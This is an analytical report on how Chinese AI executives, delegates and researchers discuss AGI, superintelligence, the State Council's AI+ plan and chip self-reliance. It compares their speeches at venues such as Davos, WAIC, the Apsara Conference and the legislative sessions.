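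The official travel advice may have led DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to decline an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Journal mentioned his absence alongside the advice. But he might well have declined anyway, because he was also avoiding publicity at home. He made no public comments and gave no interviews in the month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by The Star.

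### Money and permission from the state

State support gives executives a more attractive reason to use policy language. A local government can offer a company office space, some computing power, faster logistics and access to city and provincial leaders. Graylin heard at WAIC that the access is often the most valuable part. He also reports that the state judges regional leaders by jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A company that promises to employ people in a local AI industry therefore gives an official much more to report to superiors than one that promises AGI at an unknown date.

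Subsidies and public contracts should work in a similar way, since applicants have to show that their project fits the programme that will pay for it. Their applications therefore probably use the language of the AI+ plan. It is less certain that executives also use it in interviews, since a founder can write "deep integration with the real economy" on a form and still talk to a journalist about AGI.

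State money does not always favour applications over AGI. Beijing city's 2023 measures gave teams a reason to call their work general AI, so the prospect of reward could have prompted some of the AGI talk at companies, even while the State Council left the term out of its plan.

DeepSeek offers a rough test of whether public money discourages talk of AGI, because the company now depends on the state more than it once did. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation based on its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support. At the time of WAIC 2026, it was still pursuing AGI and was moving towards multimodal models because it considered them a prerequisite. This is only one company and the evidence is second-hand. The state may also have invested partly because of DeepSeek's ambition to build AGI.

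Officials can also influence companies through their power to approve share listings, and Ant's experience showed how late in the process they can use it. The Shanghai exchange's STAR Market accepts companies that have not made a profit, which suits model developers that spend heavily. Graylin also found Beijing reluctant to see its leading AI firms list abroad. A founder who hopes to list in Shanghai therefore needs officials to see the company as useful to the country, and using policy language is an easy way to make that case.

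Listing on a stock exchange can also push a company towards blunter language. When Zhipu applied to list in Hong Kong, it had to tell investors what could go wrong. Its filing described a substantial burden from at least half a dozen AI regulations and warned that the company might not always satisfy the regulators. Its July 2026 message to WAIC, a state-backed conference, was much more diplomatic. This does not necessarily mean Zhipu had changed its mind, because the officials there did not need to hear about its risks as investors did.

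Foreign customers may give executives a reason to avoid official wording. Few people in China pay for text chatbots, so model developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to expand overseas often resist, because state ownership can put off foreign buyers. Executives who sound too much like the state could also put them off. The rewards for echoing official wording should therefore have the most influence at companies that depend on domestic public money and less at those that sell mostly to foreign developers.

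### Speaking where officials set the terms

Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025 is an extreme case of official control over a venue. It was his first such meeting in nearly seven years (Loeb & Loeb, *Xi’s Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium*, 2025). The guests included Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng. Chinese commentators studied the footage and drew seating charts to see which companies were in favour (Gordon, *Not just Alibaba’s Jack Ma*, 2025).

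Officials chose who attended Xi's meeting with tech business leaders, and state media chose what to report from it. Xinhua's report, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, has a headline about Xi's message that private entrepreneurs' time had come. State television showed Liang, but the readout did not quote him. Seven months earlier, he had told a Chinese technology publication, "Our destination is AGI." The official record doesn't show whether he repeated that in front of Xi, so the absence of AGI from the coverage is evidence of what editors chose to include rather than what the founders said.

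WAIC is looser, though the government backs it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended in 2026 and wrote about it in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. At the leaders' speeches, held in a separate building from the crowded exhibition hall, officials and academics used careful language to signal broad ambitions and policy. The talk elsewhere was more specific. Participants in small forums discussed whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for life. At Moonshot's booth, an employee told Sacks that the company's new Kimi K3 model was "the next DeepSeek moment". The model was released close to the conference's opening, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated.

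Organisers and companies have not kept AGI out of WAIC, which suggests that the venue does not make it an awkward subject. Graylin attended a session there on AGI cooperation and thought it produced the clearest practical proposal of the week, that countries could share vocabularies, test suites and incident reports without agreeing on common rules. AGI remained part of the event in 2026, even though Xi's appearance there gave executives a strong reason to be careful. The setting may have affected what executives said alongside AGI, as when Zhipu paired the goal with a "Chinese solution" to AI governance.

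Officials have a prominent role at the World Internet Conference, held each year in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. At a forum in the town, Wang Xingxing of Unitree spoke about models that train themselves, and the provincial Party newspaper printed his remarks. He raised the subject despite the official setting, but presented it as a description of the industry, not as a goal for Unitree.

Political institutions probably constrain language more tightly. The National People's Congress, the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, its advisory body, meet every March. Company leaders with seats in either can submit proposals, which officials pass to the relevant ministries for a reply. A proposal is more likely to get a useful answer if it asks for something a ministry can do, such as funding a programme or writing a standard, and refers to a national plan the ministry already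 has to carry out. Liu Qingfeng submits such proposals, which gives him a reason to use planning language that a founder speaking on a podcast does not have. Delegates can still raise AGI, and since March 2026 they have been able to cite the Five-Year Plan's half-sentence on general AI.

### Reading speeches for where support will go

Executives can also follow official wording because it is useful information, even if nobody threatens them and they disagree with the policy. The Chinese state allocates land, credit and computing power, so a speech by the top leader helps a company guess which projects will be easy to carry out. Sacks makes this point about WAIC, where companies interpret the guidance given on stage and may benefit from aligning with it.

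Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has described the process most openly. In March 2025 he said that people underestimated the importance of Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and that it had given Alibaba the confidence to reinvest its earnings, according to NBC Bay Area. He also said that Alibaba would start hiring again. The month before, the company had announced a plan to spend $52 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. An economist at the investment firm Fidelity International had similarly described the meeting as a "very clear signal of top-level support" in an interview with CNBC Africa (2025).

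Tsai's account is useful because he names the event and says how his company responded. But it is also the account Beijing would most like to hear, and Tsai chairs a company that had suffered in the clampdown. Alibaba announced its $52 billion programme in the same month as the meeting, and a company does not usually prepare a programme that large in a few days. The meeting may have made Alibaba more willing to go ahead with plans it already had.

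Early 2025 is also difficult to use as evidence because DeepSeek released R1 in January, and the meeting followed in February. If Chinese executives sounded more confident in March, they could have been responding to Xi, to DeepSeek or to the stock market. China's leaders were responding to DeepSeek too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as seemingly surprised by Chinese developers' success and newly confident afterwards, inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraging local governments to speed up deployment. A similar change of tone at many companies would be weak evidence of guidance unless it followed something that only the government had done.

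Official speeches and plans give companies little guidance on AGI. The AI+ plan offers state support for factories, hospitals and digital assistants, which gives founders a reason to talk about those, but it contains no warning against AGI. Executives will therefore most likely add applications to their speeches without removing AGI, perhaps by describing today's products as steps towards it. The guidance could keep them from mentioning their goal of AGI only if discussing applications left no time for it.

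### How much room companies have

At WAIC 2026, the leaders of several AI labs said the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. Graylin, who reports these conversations, concluded that commercial considerations mattered more than politics. This is some of the most direct testimony available on how much freedom company leaders think they have.

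It conflicts with other reports. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Graylin offers three explanations. The lab leaders might not have known about the discussions, the government might not have settled the matter internally, or officials might have been considering something narrower than a general move to closed models.

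The lab leaders might also have known and preferred not to say. They were talking to a visitor from an American institution about a sensitive policy, and Xi had just reaffirmed China's commitment to open source at the same conference. Saying that nobody was pressing them to close their models was safe and matched the official line. The answer may have been true, but an executive under pressure could have given it too.

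Alibaba's behaviour is better evidence, because the company kept some of its models closed while the State Council and Xi were praising openness, and it has suffered no known penalty for doing so. Even though regulators had acted against it in 2020, this large company evidently thought it could depart from a stated official preference for commercial reasons. Talking about AGI is a smaller departure, because no official text discourages it and the Five-Year Plan mildly encourages research in that direction.

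If Beijing decided that AGI talk was unwelcome, outsiders might not learn of it from a published rule. Travel restrictions began as private warnings from officials in a few places, and reports of required approvals appeared more than a year later. Instructions about what to say in interviews could stay private even longer, since officials would not need to tell border guards about them.

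## Do company leaders still talk about AGI when policy favours applications?

Chinese company leaders kept talking about AGI after the State Council published the AI+ plan in August 2025, but how much they said depended on who was speaking and where. A month later, the head of Alibaba devoted a speech to superintelligence. Four months after that, executives from Tencent and Moonshot discussed the plan on a panel in Davos, and neither named AGI as a goal.

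Official readouts and legislative proposals are fair evidence about the government and the people around it, but much weaker evidence about the companies that train the largest models, whose leaders mostly speak elsewhere. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), a May 2025 commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, argues a view common abroad, that China has simply chosen adoption over AGI. It bases this on the readout of Xi's April 2025 study session and the proposals that delegates brought to the legislature in March 2024.

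The table lists the main statements on each side, in order of date.

| Speaker | Date | Venue and audience | Language | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun, state-backed scientist | March 2023 | Annual legislative session; officials and press | Chinese | A national project to build AGI |
| Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek | March 2024 | Annual legislative session | Chinese | AI+ should include AGI |
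| Zhu Songchun | 10 March 2024 | Press event at the session | Chinese | AGI as a source of productivity |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | 24 September 2025 | Apsara Conference, Hangzhou; developers and customers | Chinese | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Eddie Wu | 7 November 2025 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen; officials and industry | Chinese | The AI+ plan, then AGI, with superintelligence far off |
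| Dowson Tong, Tencent; Yutong Zhang, Moonshot | 21 January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos; international business audience | English | Adoption, cost and efficiency |
| Lei Jun, Xiaomi; Zhou Hongyi, 360 | March 2026 | Annual legislative session | Chinese | Robots, agents and computing power to run them |
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | March 2026 | Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing; policymakers and investors | Chinese | AI that improves itself |
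| University and company researchers | September 2026 | Research paper | English | Five stages towards self-improving AI |

### Following the plan at Davos

The Davos panel was about the AI+ plan itself, which made it easy for executives to follow policy. Guan Xin of the state broadcaster CGTN moderated. The panelists included Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business; Zhang, Moonshot's president; Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University; and Hisham Alrayes, who heads the financial group GFH.

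Gong told the audience that the plan doesn't mention AGI or chips. He was right about AGI but wrong about chips, since clause 9 supports work on AI chips. He thought the government understood the importance of both but was putting more emphasis on spreading AI through production and daily life. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026) attributes these remarks to Alrayes, but Guan had just put the question to the professor, and the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* correctly attributes them to Gong.

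Guan then asked Zhang what she thought of an approach that focuses on diffusion and does not mention AGI, and what was helping or blocking adoption. Zhang answered only the second question. She talked about the size of China's manufacturing and retail industries and the public's openness to new technology. She said job applicants now send Moonshot websites they have built with AI coding tools instead of CVs. In an interview in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says Moonshot describes its goal as "AGI and globalization". Zhang therefore passed up an obvious chance to mention that goal. She may have been tactful on a panel about government policy, or she may have answered the easier question, as panellists often do.

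Tong mentioned AGI only to play it down. He said people tend to imagine one big system and call it AGI, when many types of model serve different purposes. His examples were accountants and designers at Tencent who build their own tools, retailers who use image models to design products faster, and drug companies looking for new compounds. He wanted AI to be cheap enough to reach everyone, "leaving nobody behind".

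Tong's remarks fit both the AI+ plan and what he sells. Tencent's cloud business offers tools that work with any company's models, and he named Moonshot as a partner. A customer who believed that one system would soon do everything would have less reason to buy those tools. One would expect a cloud executive to make these remarks with or without a State Council plan, so they are weak evidence that policy changed what Tong said.

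Geopolitechs introduces the transcript by saying the panellists broadly agreed that China was not treating AI as a race centred on AGI. Gong said something like this, Tong came close, and Zhang took no position. Zhang described an achievement in basic research rather than an application. She said Moonshot had matched leading models with 1% of the resources of comparable frontier labs, partly through a more efficient training method and a faster design for the part of a model that relates words to one another. Alrayes, the foreign investor, was the only speaker who talked about winning a race, and thought AI+ showed a serious desire to do so.

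### From an AGI project to factory robots

The annual legislative sessions offer a longer record, because some of the same people have brought AI proposals to Beijing every March. Nancy Yu points out in *Two Sessions on AI* that the full texts of the proposals are not public. Outsiders therefore depend on what delegates tell journalists and what editors print. Editors at state newspapers probably prefer a proposal about AI in hospitals to one about machines smarter than people.

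The boldest call for AGI came in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared and a year before the government began using the term AI+. Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, asked China to give AGI the same status as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him comparing AGI's influence in information technology to that of the atomic bomb. About eight weeks later the Politburo mentioned general AI for the first time, though the timing alone does not show that he influenced it.

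The demand for a national AGI project came from a scientist whose institute already had AGI in its name. Company leaders asked for less in 2023. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, wanted a Chinese version of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership, along with national open-source projects. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek wanted a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train large models on Chinese hardware. Both were reacting to ChatGPT and wanted to catch up with it.

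In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang put an "AI+ initiative" in his annual work report. Nancy Yu found that most delegates took this to mean upgrading industry, that only a handful mentioned AGI research, and that most now saw AGI as a distant goal. Zhou called 2024 "year zero" for finding places to use AI and asked state-owned companies to lead the way. Qian Feng, an engineering professor, called AI merely a tool for solving manufacturing's problems. Yang Jie, chairman of the state-owned operator China Mobile, wanted a faster move from "+AI", which treats AI as an aid, to "AI+", which treats it as infrastructure. But Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals* reports that one executive, He Han of Tianyu Digital Technology, asked for more attention to training people in AGI.

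Zhou thought China needed more time to catch up with the United States in general-purpose models but could find its own path in applications. He did not rely on the premier's report for this view. A businessman could reach the same conclusion by looking at OpenAI's products, and the premier's advisers may have reached it the same way.

#### Two men who kept AGI in view

In 2024, Liu Qingfeng went against the trend by telling China Economic News that AGI was the focal point of global technological competition and that AI+ should include the pursuit of it. He wanted the state to pay for basic research on algorithms, for computing and data infrastructure, and for studies of the ethical questions AGI would raise. Liu was closer to the state than almost any other AI executive, yet he kept promoting AGI. He used AI+, the new policy term, to argue for funding it, and his company, iFlytek, would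 have been well placed to receive some of the money.

Zhu Songchun also kept AGI as his goal but changed his reasons for it to match the leadership's vocabulary. In 2023 he had justified the goal by comparing it to the atomic bomb. On 10 March 2024 he told reporters that AGI had become a typical example of "new quality productive forces", a phrase Xi had coined the previous September for growth driven by technological breakthroughs. As evidence he cited the virtual child his institute had built, and said its successors would help with housework and look after the elderly. CGTN (2024) reported that he hoped to find a technical path suited to China's national conditions.

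Zhu continued to talk about AGI outside the legislature. In January 2025 he told a business forum at Peking University that the race to general AI was also a struggle to control the narrative, and urged China to explore several routes instead of concentrating on large language models that need huge amounts of data and computing power (Zhu, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). That advice resembles the "several technical paths" that the State Council endorsed seven months later.

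#### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The proposals that newspapers reported around the delegates' March 2025 meeting did not return to AGI. DeepSeek, a company that wanted to build AGI, had released R1, China's most celebrated model, about six weeks earlier, which suggests that the delegates' interest in AGI did not follow the country's technical progress. Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025) reports that before the session, delegates planned to raise a law to promote AI, its use in teaching and medicine, and the labelling of deepfakes. The epidemiologist Zhang Wenhong wanted AI in local clinics that lack specialists (China Daily's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025)).

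Liu Qingfeng made nine suggestions that year. HyperAI lists "independent and controllable" large models first, followed by subjects such as medicine, education, jobs, smart devices and technology for elderly and disabled people. Science and Technology Daily (2025) highlighted his suggestion to add AI skills to the national curriculum, and printed it beside a request from Xiaomi founder Lei Jun for clear legal limits on AI that copies people's faces and voices.

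By March 2026 the business proposals were even closer to the government's plans. Lei filed five proposals under the headings "AI+" and "new quality productive forces", including one on using humanoid robots in factories (San Yan Technology's *Lei Jun submitted five proposals at the Two Sessions* (2026)). He also said that many of Xiaomi's businesses had links to AI+, according to a NetEase article. Zhou presented a "six forces model" of electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity, with AI agents at the centre (China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026)).

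Zhou also wanted the state to plan computing centres for running finished models, using Chinese chips from an "independent and controllable" supply chain. Guo Yufeng of the chipmaker Phytium said the industry should stop accumulating computing power and start earning a return on it. *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use* (Lv and Zhu) describes both proposals, which put spending on using AI ahead of spending on training larger models. Liu asked for AI courses from primary school upwards, and for simpler taxes and subsidised software for "one-person companies", whose founders use AI in place of staff (China Securities Journal (2026)).

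Well-known executives asked for robots, agents and school courses at the same session that approved the Five-Year Plan, which mentions general AI in half a sentence. They seem to have been asking for what the government was ready to fund and what their own companies could sell. The plan's mention of general AI suggests that they were not merely avoiding a forbidden subject.

Another, simpler cause of the trend is who holds the seats. The businesspeople in these reports run a security firm, a maker of phones and cars (Xiaomi), a chip company and a speech-technology company (iFlytek). Only iFlytek's future, and to some extent Xiaomi's, depends on having the most capable model. Their proposals show that AGI faded from one political venue, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot lost interest.

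Liu is the best test case because he appears in all four years. He talked first about catching up with ChatGPT, then about AGI, then about "independent and controllable" models, and finally about schools and small businesses. Some of his requests changed less than his vocabulary, since he asked for models built on Chinese technology in both 2023 and 2025. He called this programme AGI in 2024, and he could stop using the term while still pursuing the same programme.

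### Superintelligence at an Alibaba conference

Eddie Wu gave his speech on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba Cloud's annual developer event. He defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, not in the weaker official sense of "general-purpose AI". In the translation published in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he said that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable". He said it would free people from 80% of routine work. Superintelligence would follow, and could produce "super scientists" to work on medicine, climate change and interstellar travel.

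Wu described three stages in getting there. In the first, models learned from text people had put on the internet. In the second, which he said had already begun, they assist people by using software tools, writing code and operating devices. In the third, they would surpass people, for which he gave two conditions.

One condition is access to raw data from the physical world. Wu said that a car company's chief executive plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, and that an AI given the same material has only second-hand knowledge. If it could see all the data the vehicles produce, it could design a far better car. The other condition is that models learn by themselves, building their own training infrastructure, improving the flow of data and upgrading their own architecture. This amounts to recursive self-improvement, and Wu presented it as the step that leads to superintelligence.

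Chinese coverage made the company's commitment sound firmer than the transcript does. Li Wenyao (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, reported that AGI was already a "certain event" (确定性事件) and that Alibaba's ultimate goal was an AI able to improve itself and surpass people in every respect. In the English transcript, Wu describes superintelligence as where AI is heading and says Alibaba's investment will help bring about that era. The difference is small, but it affects how literally one should take "ultimate goal". The Chinese website of the state-run Global Times published Li's report, so at least one state outlet was willing to publicise the stronger version.

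#### Where the speech served policy

Wu did not mention the AI+ plan in Hangzhou, although the State Council had published it only four weeks before. Much of what he said still fit the plan. He said Alibaba had chosen openness for its Qwen models and wanted them to become the "Android" of the AI era. It had released more than 300 of them, and developers had downloaded them over 600 million times and built more than 170,000 variants. Qwen was already, by these figures, the kind of internationally influential open-source project the State Council had asked for.

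He also talked about things the State Council wanted. He described AI spreading through logistics, manufacturing, biomedicine and finance, and promised at the end to work with partners to "embed AI into every industry". He also mentioned Alibaba's own chips and the $52 billion investment programme it had announced in February.

According to Wu, AI has to work inside factories, cars and offices to collect the data that would take it past human ability, so a company can pursue industrial applications and superintelligence with the same investment. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds a similar idea among Chinese scientists, who tend to expect human-level AI to come from contact with the physical world and not from software alone. She suggests that China's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips shaped this expectation. If she is right, China's industrial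 position gives executives as much reason to combine AGI with applications as any government document does.

Another explanation is commercial. Wu predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive worldwide and that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 graphics chips working for them. He expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. A listed company spending this much needs shareholders to believe that demand will be enormous, and the prospect of superintelligence gives them a good reason to. Releasing Qwen models for free also helps the business, because developers who start with one may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it.

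Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, thought Wu was breaking with years of caution, and called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Chief executives of big Chinese technology companies had preferred phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries" and "inclusive AI", and had mostly avoided grand visions since Jack Ma's speech in 2020. Afra linked the change to the confidence that followed DeepSeek's success. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, was more sceptical in his introduction to the article. He found Wu sincere, but thought the growth of the cloud business, the spending plan and the jump in the share price probably explained more.

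Neither explanation requires a signal from Beijing. The State Council's AI+ plan left out even AGI, so it did not prompt Wu to talk about superintelligence, but it did not deter him either. Officials showed no sign of displeasure, and six weeks later Wu appeared on stage at the World Internet Conference, where the state has far more control over the programme.

### One passage, marked up

Wu's speech in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025 is the better one to analyse, because he discussed some of the same topics in front of officials. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) gives an English transcript, edited for length. Its second and third paragraphs, which follow a short opening on the year's progress, are shown below and compared with the Chinese text of the AI+ plan.

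| What Wu said, in order | From policy? | Reason for the marking |
|---|---|---|
| The State Council's August opinions set the goal of fully entering "a new stage" of smart economy and society by 2035 | Yes | Nearly word for word from the plan (全面步入智能经济和智能社会发展新阶段) |
| He is confident that the goal is "within reach" | In support of it | The plan has a goal but no forecast. Wu adds a public vote of confidence |
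| AI will bring the "liberation of productivity" | Probably | Party leaders have spoken of liberating the productive forces since Deng Xiaoping's time, and the plan calls for a "revolutionary leap" in them |
| It will also liberate "humanity itself" | No | Close to Wu's line in Hangzhou about freeing people from routine work |
| AI first learns from humans | No | The first of his three stages from September |
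| AI is at the "very beginning" of a transition to AGI | No | The plan does not mention AGI |
| Agents can do many digital tasks and operate some devices | Partly | The plan has adoption targets for agents and smart devices, but everyone in the industry uses these words |
| Superintelligence will learn autonomously and improve itself | No | His third stage from September |
| It will surpass humans, but this is "far in the future" | No | The delay is Wu's own addition, and he had not put it this way in Hangzhou |

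Wu began with the policy language and then spoke openly about AGI and superintelligence. He said AI was moving so fast that the government's ten-year goal looked achievable, and he used the three stages to describe where that progress would lead. Officials could take the speech as a chief executive's endorsement of the State Council's timetable, and investors as a sign that Alibaba's ambitions had not changed.

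The main difference from September is how close Wu made superintelligence sound. In Hangzhou he said the path to it was "becoming clearer before our eyes", but in Wuzhen he described it as far off. Little in the technology could have justified that change in six weeks, so the different audience is the more likely explanation. The comparison needs some caution, because the Wuzhen speech was much shorter and Zhang Xinyue's transcript is an edited translation. The wording shifts even within her article, where the introduction has Wu calling AGI "a present reality" although in the transcript he says only that the transition towards it has begun.

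The rest of the Wuzhen speech contains more official language than this passage. Wu spent several paragraphs on "technological inclusivity", meaning access to AI for children, elderly people and those with disabilities. The State Council had used the equivalent Chinese phrase, 技术普惠, in its aims for 2030. Wu closed by promising an "open, collaborative, secure, and inclusive" future. This is almost exactly the conference's official theme, which CGTN's *2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights 'AI Plus'* (2025) gives as an "Open, Cooperative, Secure and Inclusive Future of Digital Intelligence".

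Marking up a speech in this way shows where the words came from, but not why Wu borrowed them. He may believe in wider access to AI, may have wanted to please his hosts, or may have let a speechwriter start from the conference brochure. Comparing his two speeches is more useful because the speaker, the company and the three stages are the same in both. In Wuzhen he still talked about AGI, but he added references to the State Council and inclusivity and described a longer wait for superintelligence than he had in Hangzhou.

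### Self-improvement as a goal in 2026

Wu had described self-improving AI as a distant third stage, but in 2026 some Chinese developers began to treat it as work for the coming year. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would dominate the field in the year ahead and said her team could already see an "actionable path" to it. She was speaking to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

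Lei Jun, who runs Luo's employer, Xiaomi, had been at the legislature earlier that month asking for robots in factories. Both spoke for the company at officially backed events in Beijing, so state involvement alone cannot explain why Lei talked about applications and Luo about AI that improves itself. The form of the event is a better explanation, because Lei was submitting requests that ministries would have to answer, whereas Luo was giving a technical forecast. Their jobs also differ, since Lei sells cars and phones and Luo trains a model.

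Luo counts as a company leader in the broad sense used here because she speaks publicly for Xiaomi's AI work, but she does not set its budget. Statements by leaders who set budgets are more informative. Chorzempa told Thompson that labs talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. Executives on these calls address shareholders, who can hold them to what they say. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Thompson thought people had become less certain that China was not pursuing AGI, partly because of leaked remarks that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made privately to investors.

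Company leaders can use "self-evolution" for anything from models that generate some of their own training data to a machine that designs its successor. Models that generate some of their own training data are ordinary engineering in 2026, so a founder who announces them has revealed little about AGI. Neither Luo nor Wang Xingxing of Unitree promised a system that needs no people. In the industry's training loop, as Wang described it in November, people still scored the results.

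Researchers have been more explicit about the far end of that range. In September 2026 a group from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement". The paper sets out five stages by which AI could come to improve itself without human intervention, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported. The word "genuine" suggests that the group does not regard today's partly automated training as recursive self-improvement. Thompson notes a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that would govern its own improvement, which they call "L5" AI.

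The paper came out two months after Xi warned about AI's risks at WAIC, so employees of large companies could evidently still publish on the subject. The paper is weaker evidence of what those companies intend. Technology companies let staff publish with university colleagues for many reasons, including recruitment, and an employee who helps write a list of stages does not commit the employer to reaching the last one. Wu's speech in Hangzhou explained less precisely how self-improvement would work, but he could direct $52 billion towards it.

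## How do self-reliance goals affect talk of chips and competition with the United States?

Leaders of Chinese AI companies say in public that they have far fewer chips than their American rivals, and some doubt that they will catch up soon. Beijing's policy of self-reliance does not seem to stop them from saying so, perhaps because Xi has admitted the weakness himself. They are more guarded about whose chips they buy. Much of what outsiders know about those purchases comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his investors, which DeepSeek has not authenticated.

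### Self-reliance without a "race"

At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi called for concentrated work on "high-end microchips and foundational software". He wanted China to build AI hardware and software that are "independent and controllable", which some translators render as "autonomous and controllable". DigiChina's editors explain "independent" here as free of troublesome foreign dependence or interference. The phrase is about who can cut off the supply, so a Chinese chip can qualify even if it is slower than one from the American company Nvidia.

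In the same speech, Xi said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He told officials to face the gaps squarely (正视差距) and redouble their efforts. Company leaders can therefore say they are behind without contradicting him. Executives who complain about a chip shortage even support the policy, as long as they present the shortage as something China will overcome.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is more urgent, calling for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies. The phrase comes from the Party's recommendations of October 2025, which list integrated circuits first among the fields. The same plan directs officials only to "explore" general AI, so a founder who wants state support probably has more to gain from talking about Chinese chips than about AGI.

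Analysts disagree about how much Beijing's push for self-reliance is about competing with the United States. In DigiChina's forum on the April session, Paul Triolo read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls. He thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it against them, and concluded "game on for AI supremacy". Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, thought the same readout showed a government protecting itself from shocks, as governments everywhere were doing.

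Xi also told the Politburo to keep a firm hold on the initiative (主动权) in developing and governing AI. Yet the readout describes AI as an international public good, and three months later Premier Li Qiang warned at WAIC that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These positions are compatible if having the initiative means being able to act without another country's permission. A government can want that without needing to win a race to AGI, which is how people in Washington commonly describe the competition.

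Beijing also has a practical reason to reject the idea of a race, because it makes selling chips to China look like helping an opponent. But its own documents do not always clearly reject that idea. The Five-Year Plan's "commanding heights" is a military metaphor for a position that only one rival can hold. Officials object less to competing than to being cast as America's opponent in a contest for AGI.

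### The odds that lab leaders gave in public

Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026, shortly after Zhipu's share listing. Leaders from four of China's main model developers spoke, and a popular technology account published a transcript. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of it.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, raised the gap with the United States in his talk. He said that China's success with open models had led some people to think it had overtaken America, when the gap "might still be widening". Most American models are closed, so comparing only open models makes China look stronger than it is. Chinese developers, he said, were playing in open source to make themselves feel good. The State Council had promoted open-source AI only five months earlier, and Zhipu sells to state customers,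 but Tang was the summit's convener and evidently saw no need to soften his criticism.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, later asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Only one of the four panellists gave a number.

| Panellist | Odds | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" | China quickly reproduces and improves on what others discover, but needs better chipmaking, more business customers and more people willing to take risks |
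| Lin Junyang, Alibaba's Qwen | 20%, which he called very optimistic | The United States may have 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and spends much of it on new research |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No number, but hopeful | China caught up on the internet after a late start, and should do best in consumer products |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No number | China's company labs are behind in research, but younger researchers take more risks and conditions are improving |

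Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a talk but did not join the panel. He spoke mainly about getting more out of limited resources, including a training method that he said doubled Moonshot's data efficiency. He also defended AGI in grander terms than anyone on the panel. He said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, an answer he borrowed from his company's Kimi model.

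Lin called Li's question "dangerous". He explained that speakers at such an occasion are not supposed to pour cold water on things, which sounds more like a worry about being impolite than about how officials would react. But he still answered that Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet its commitments to customers, which left little for experiments.

Yao's doubts were about chips and people. He named lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, as one of the main bottlenecks, along with the software developers need to use Chinese chips. These are close to the core technologies Xi listed. But Yao put more weight on China's shortage of researchers who will attempt something nobody has shown to be possible. When Li asked him which company would most likely make the next big advance, he named OpenAI, where he had worked.

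The panelists' remarks on self-reliance came from engineering problems they had met at work, and Lin's example would make sense even in a country with no chip policy. He recalled that Alibaba's chip team had asked him in 2021 whether AI models would still have the same basic design in three years, because a new chip takes that long to produce. He could not tell them, and the two teams barely understood each other. The design did last, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. He now hoped someone would design the next model and the next chip together.

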